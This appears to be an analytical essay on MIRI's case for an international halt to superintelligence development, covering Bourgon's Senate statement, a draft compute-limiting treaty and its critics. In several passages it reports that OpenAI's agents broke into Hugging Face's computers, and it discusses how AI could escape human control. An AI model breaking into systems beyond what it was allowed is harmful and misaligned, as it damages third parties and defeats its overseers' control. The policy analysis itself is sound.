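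Evidence about politicians is mostly secondhand. MIRI said in late 2025 that its meetings with policymakers had become more productive over the year, and that several members of Congress had told it the book had influenced their thinking. Such comments may partly reflect politeness, and MIRI said it remained to be seen how much of this would lead to action. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). But on 30 April Senator Bernie Sanders said there had been "no serious discussion" in the Senate about the threat to human existence.

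Public attention then rose sharply in September, mainly because of events outside MIRI. In the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (*AISN #81*), Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) traced the surge to Coxon's resignation and the company heads' calls for a slowdown. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers, which made the danger easier to believe. MIRI may have made some people readier to take these events seriously, but nobody has measured by how much. Also in September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which Congress has not passed.

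## Bourgon's case for an international halt

Bourgon argued for a halt at a US Senate forum in late 2023, almost three years before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. The forum, on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", was one of the AI Insight Forums, a series in which senators heard from outside specialists. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked those present for their "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. In his written statement, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), dated 29 November, Bourgon gave no figure but called human extinction the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment.

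### The Senate statement

Bourgon's first of three claims was that developers would probably soon be able to build AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. He admitted that nobody knew how many years away this was, but a growing number of researchers thought it might happen within a decade. He expected progress to continue past the human level. Chess programs had quickly and permanently overtaken human players, and he expected AI to do the same in science, persuasion and strategies for gaining power.

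He then argued that building such a system with anything like current knowledge would lead to loss of control. Humans have wiped out many species without ill will, because human goals conflicted with the interests of those species, and a more capable AI could do the same to humans. Preventing this would take at least a deep understanding of how AI systems work, which nobody had. Bourgon hoped that alignment was solvable but thought the research might take generations. He told the senators that the AI systems of the time did not threaten human existence.

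Finally, Bourgon claimed that the United States could sharply reduce the danger by acting immediately. He proposed a new federal office with the power to license frontier AI development. In the meantime, the government could make companies test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute, which could stop development in a national security emergency. He had noticed a gap in President Biden's recent executive order. Developers had to report the results of any tests they ran, but the wording left it unclear whether they had to run any, so a company could avoid reporting dangerous capabilities by not testing for them.

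Bourgon wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries that would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. Export controls would keep advanced chips from everyone outside the coalition. He asked Congress to set up a registry of AI chips showing their location, owner and use. He also wanted Congress to support work toward an alliance that would confine all frontier hardware to a limited number of monitored computing clusters. The same rules would apply to every member, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

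Little of this has become federal policy. Congress has not created the licensing office, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Some states have gone further, and the lawmakers behind three state laws called recent incidents with AI agents a warning shot in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). European law also requires companies to report AI incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* reports that OpenAI told European regulators about its models' break-in at Hugging Face. It adds that some assessments suggest the American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

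MIRI has kept the registry and the monitored clusters in its later proposals but changed the coalition. In 2023 Bourgon described a US-led group that would deny chips to outsiders, and he did not mention China. By 2026 he wanted China to help found the coalition.

### The 2026 interview

In his May 2026 Clearer Thinking interview, Bourgon still found the lack of understanding the most convincing reason to stop, and he compared much of today's safety work to papering over faults. He thought that gaining this understanding would leave other problems. Someone would still have to decide what a superintelligence should value, stop less careful developers from building a different one, and keep its owners from gaining too much power.

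Bourgon said his estimate of the danger changes with his mood. On some days he puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 75 percent or more, and on others at about 25 percent. He considers both unacceptable, since nobody would board an aircraft with a one-in-four chance of crashing. MIRI reports that its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively soon.

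On his better days, Bourgon is about as worried as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whom he quoted as giving a 25 percent chance that things go very badly. On those days, the two disagree mostly about what to do. Bourgon's lower estimate makes his case easier to accept, because listeners don't have to believe that disaster is nearly certain. But it also makes the downsides of a halt and the chance that it fails matter more.

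Bourgon said the American and Chinese governments lack a good official channel for talking about AI. As a small first step toward an agreement, he would open one with a subject on which both could gain. American companies mostly keep their best models private, while Chinese companies more often release theirs for anyone to download. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos can now find and exploit software flaws as well as most of the world's experts, and neither government wants criminals to have that ability. The two could agree to keep their companies from openly releasing models that have it. Each could check the other's compliance fairly easily, since open releases are public.

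Later steps would include disclosures about AI systems, advance notice of large training runs and better accounting of chips. The two countries' 2024 agreement to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons is a small precedent. Still, Bourgon doubted that there would be 10 or 20 years to build up slowly.

This approach is in tension with MIRI's communications strategy, in which Duleba refused to soften the group's demands because compromise would make laws too weak. Bourgon avoids a direct contradiction by admitting that his first step would not solve the main problem. But negotiations can stall, and two governments that had dealt with the hacking danger might decide they had done enough, which is close to the outcome Duleba wanted to avoid.

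### The draft agreement

The steps are meant to lead to something like the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They thank Bourgon for his feedback. Under the treaty, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could add members later, and a technical body under it would track chips and monitor training.

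The main limits depend on the size of a training run, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give approval before the run starts, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. People may keep using existing models but may not add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to them.

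These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms make models more capable with the same amount of computing.

Countries would also have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and put it in a monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. The cluster rule supports the training limits by making large secret runs very slow. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 16 of them run at 40 percent of full speed, together they manage

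16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

At that rate they need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50 percent utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which the chips do faster. On either estimate, someone with an unregistered cluster could exceed the lower threshold but would find it impractical to reach the upper one.

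This protection weakens if algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that pace, developers would need 1/81 as much, and the 16 chips in the first calculation could match today's five-year run in about three weeks. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, while allowing work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis.

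A country that suspects cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's call for one. But the council must agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own soil. Scher and colleagues would partly make up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence operations, with access to everything the technical body learns.

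The draft also allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence, including in countries that never signed. Members promise not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression. It is hard to know whether a nuclear-armed country would keep that promise after a strike on its data centre.

### Objections and Bourgon's replies

Greenberg asked Bourgon about the benefits a halt would delay, such as cures for most diseases or a superb tutor for every child. Bourgon said this weighs on him. He wants those things eventually, but thinks a reckless race would probably leave nobody alive to enjoy them. He would keep today's chatbots, self-driving cars and scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. MIRI goes further on its website, calling for AI development to stop "altogether" until someone solves alignment.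 Bourgon admits that even his narrower halt would mean losing some safe and useful systems, because nobody knows where the danger begins.

Bourgon has several answers to the worry about cheating. Inspectors could begin with simple methods borrowed from nuclear agreements. Later, chips could carry a licence that the owner must keep renewing, so that a chip in the wrong hands would stop working. Bourgon said most of the necessary hardware exists, and that the main difficulty is keeping owners from tampering with it. He also thinks a large AI data centre is easier to prevent than a uranium enrichment plant, because one company in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the chips and one in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce them.

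That argument is stronger for new chips than for those already sold. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find a site with 100,000 chips easily and one with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. At the speed in the first calculation, 1,000 hidden chips would complete a forbidden 10²⁴ run in about a month. With 2025 algorithms, the resulting model would be no more advanced than others from that year, so a single violation need not be a disaster. A violation would be much more serious if the cheats had also secretly improved their algorithms. In a talk summarised as *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher acknowledged that harmless and dangerous AI work are hard to tell apart.

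Bourgon accepts that algorithms will probably keep improving despite any ban. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that AI could become far more efficient, and someone might eventually build a dangerous system on a few desktop computers. He therefore calls the agreement a stopgap that might hold for 10 or 20 years. That estimate is hard to reconcile with his warning to the Senate that alignment might take generations. A halt would still give researchers more time, but if both estimates are right, it would end before they finished.

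The fear of a surveillance state follows from the same problem. Under the draft, officials could interview AI researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Bourgon does not want to live in a police state and hopes that social disapproval would deter much of the forbidden research. He pointed out that many scientists could genetically modify human embryos but few try, because those who do lose their funding and reputation. However, a more capable AI is worth far more to a company or an army than a modified embryo, so the temptation to break the taboo would be much stronger.

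Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, but reply that an uncontrolled race is worse because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of a superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but it is less reassuring about the later years of a long halt, when better algorithms could make ordinary computers dangerous. Scher and colleagues do not know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

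Bourgon often compares AI to nuclear weapons but grants that the comparison has limits. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, so everyone knew what they could do, whereas nobody can point to a superintelligence. Nuclear technology also had no great commercial benefits to give up, apart from nuclear power. He and Greenberg agreed that governments had slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Bourgon called this a tragedy because the lost benefits were so large. It does show that governments can hold back a valuable technology, but also that they can do so for poor reasons.

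Bourgon does not know how world leaders would come to agree on the danger. He takes hope from Ronald Reagan, who was depressed for two weeks after watching *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Bourgon believes the film helped lead Reagan to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev, though the two leaders did not sign their treaty on intermediate-range missiles until 1987, four years after it came out. Bourgon also thinks Donald Trump likes deals and would see AI very differently if he believed in the risk.

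Other politicians have been cautious too. MINT Lab's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the news site Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's proposed pause. None endorsed it, and about half did not reply. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft agreement answers that political will often seems absent until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly produces it. Such shifts do happen, but that is no reason to expect one in time. Scher wrote in a 2026 policy statement, listed among MIRI's updates, that the danger had only recently become known in the policy world. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed the statement for the institute.

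### A challenge to the premise

All these replies assume that superintelligence would probably escape control. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, reject that assumption in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. (Matthew Barnett is not MIRI's Peter Barnett.) They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the target of their criticism, offers parables instead of evidence.

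The book compares training an AI to evolution, which produced creatures with desires nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can adjust only an animal's genes, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like how a person learns from their upbringing, which shapes their values fairly predictably. They also see no sharp line between systems too weak to do harm and systems too strong to stop, so they argue that developers would have time to notice and fix problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

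The first argument only slightly weakens Bourgon's case, which relies more on ignorance than on any prediction of strange desires. The second challenges it more directly, because what Barnett and colleagues regard as successful repair is what Bourgon calls papering over. The record so far fits both views. Developers have made models much more obedient, yet OpenAI's models still broke into Hugging Face. Barnett and colleagues could say that the fault appeared while it could still be corrected, and Bourgon could say that years of corrections had not prevented it. They disagree about whether repairs that work on systems people can still stop will also work on ones they can't, and nobody can test that safely in advance.

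### Whether companies can slow down alone

Bourgon told Greenberg that if one careful company stopped, a less careful one would take the lead. He would welcome an agreement among companies, especially if it included Chinese ones, but understood that competition law might forbid it.

Six months later, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, acting on its own, had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The decision showed that a leading company can slow down by choice, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Their estimate supports Bourgon's view that acting alone achieves little.

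His legal worry has also proved reasonable. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage such an agreement, though it does not establish that one would be illegal. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

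An exemption would still leave the Chinese companies outside. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.
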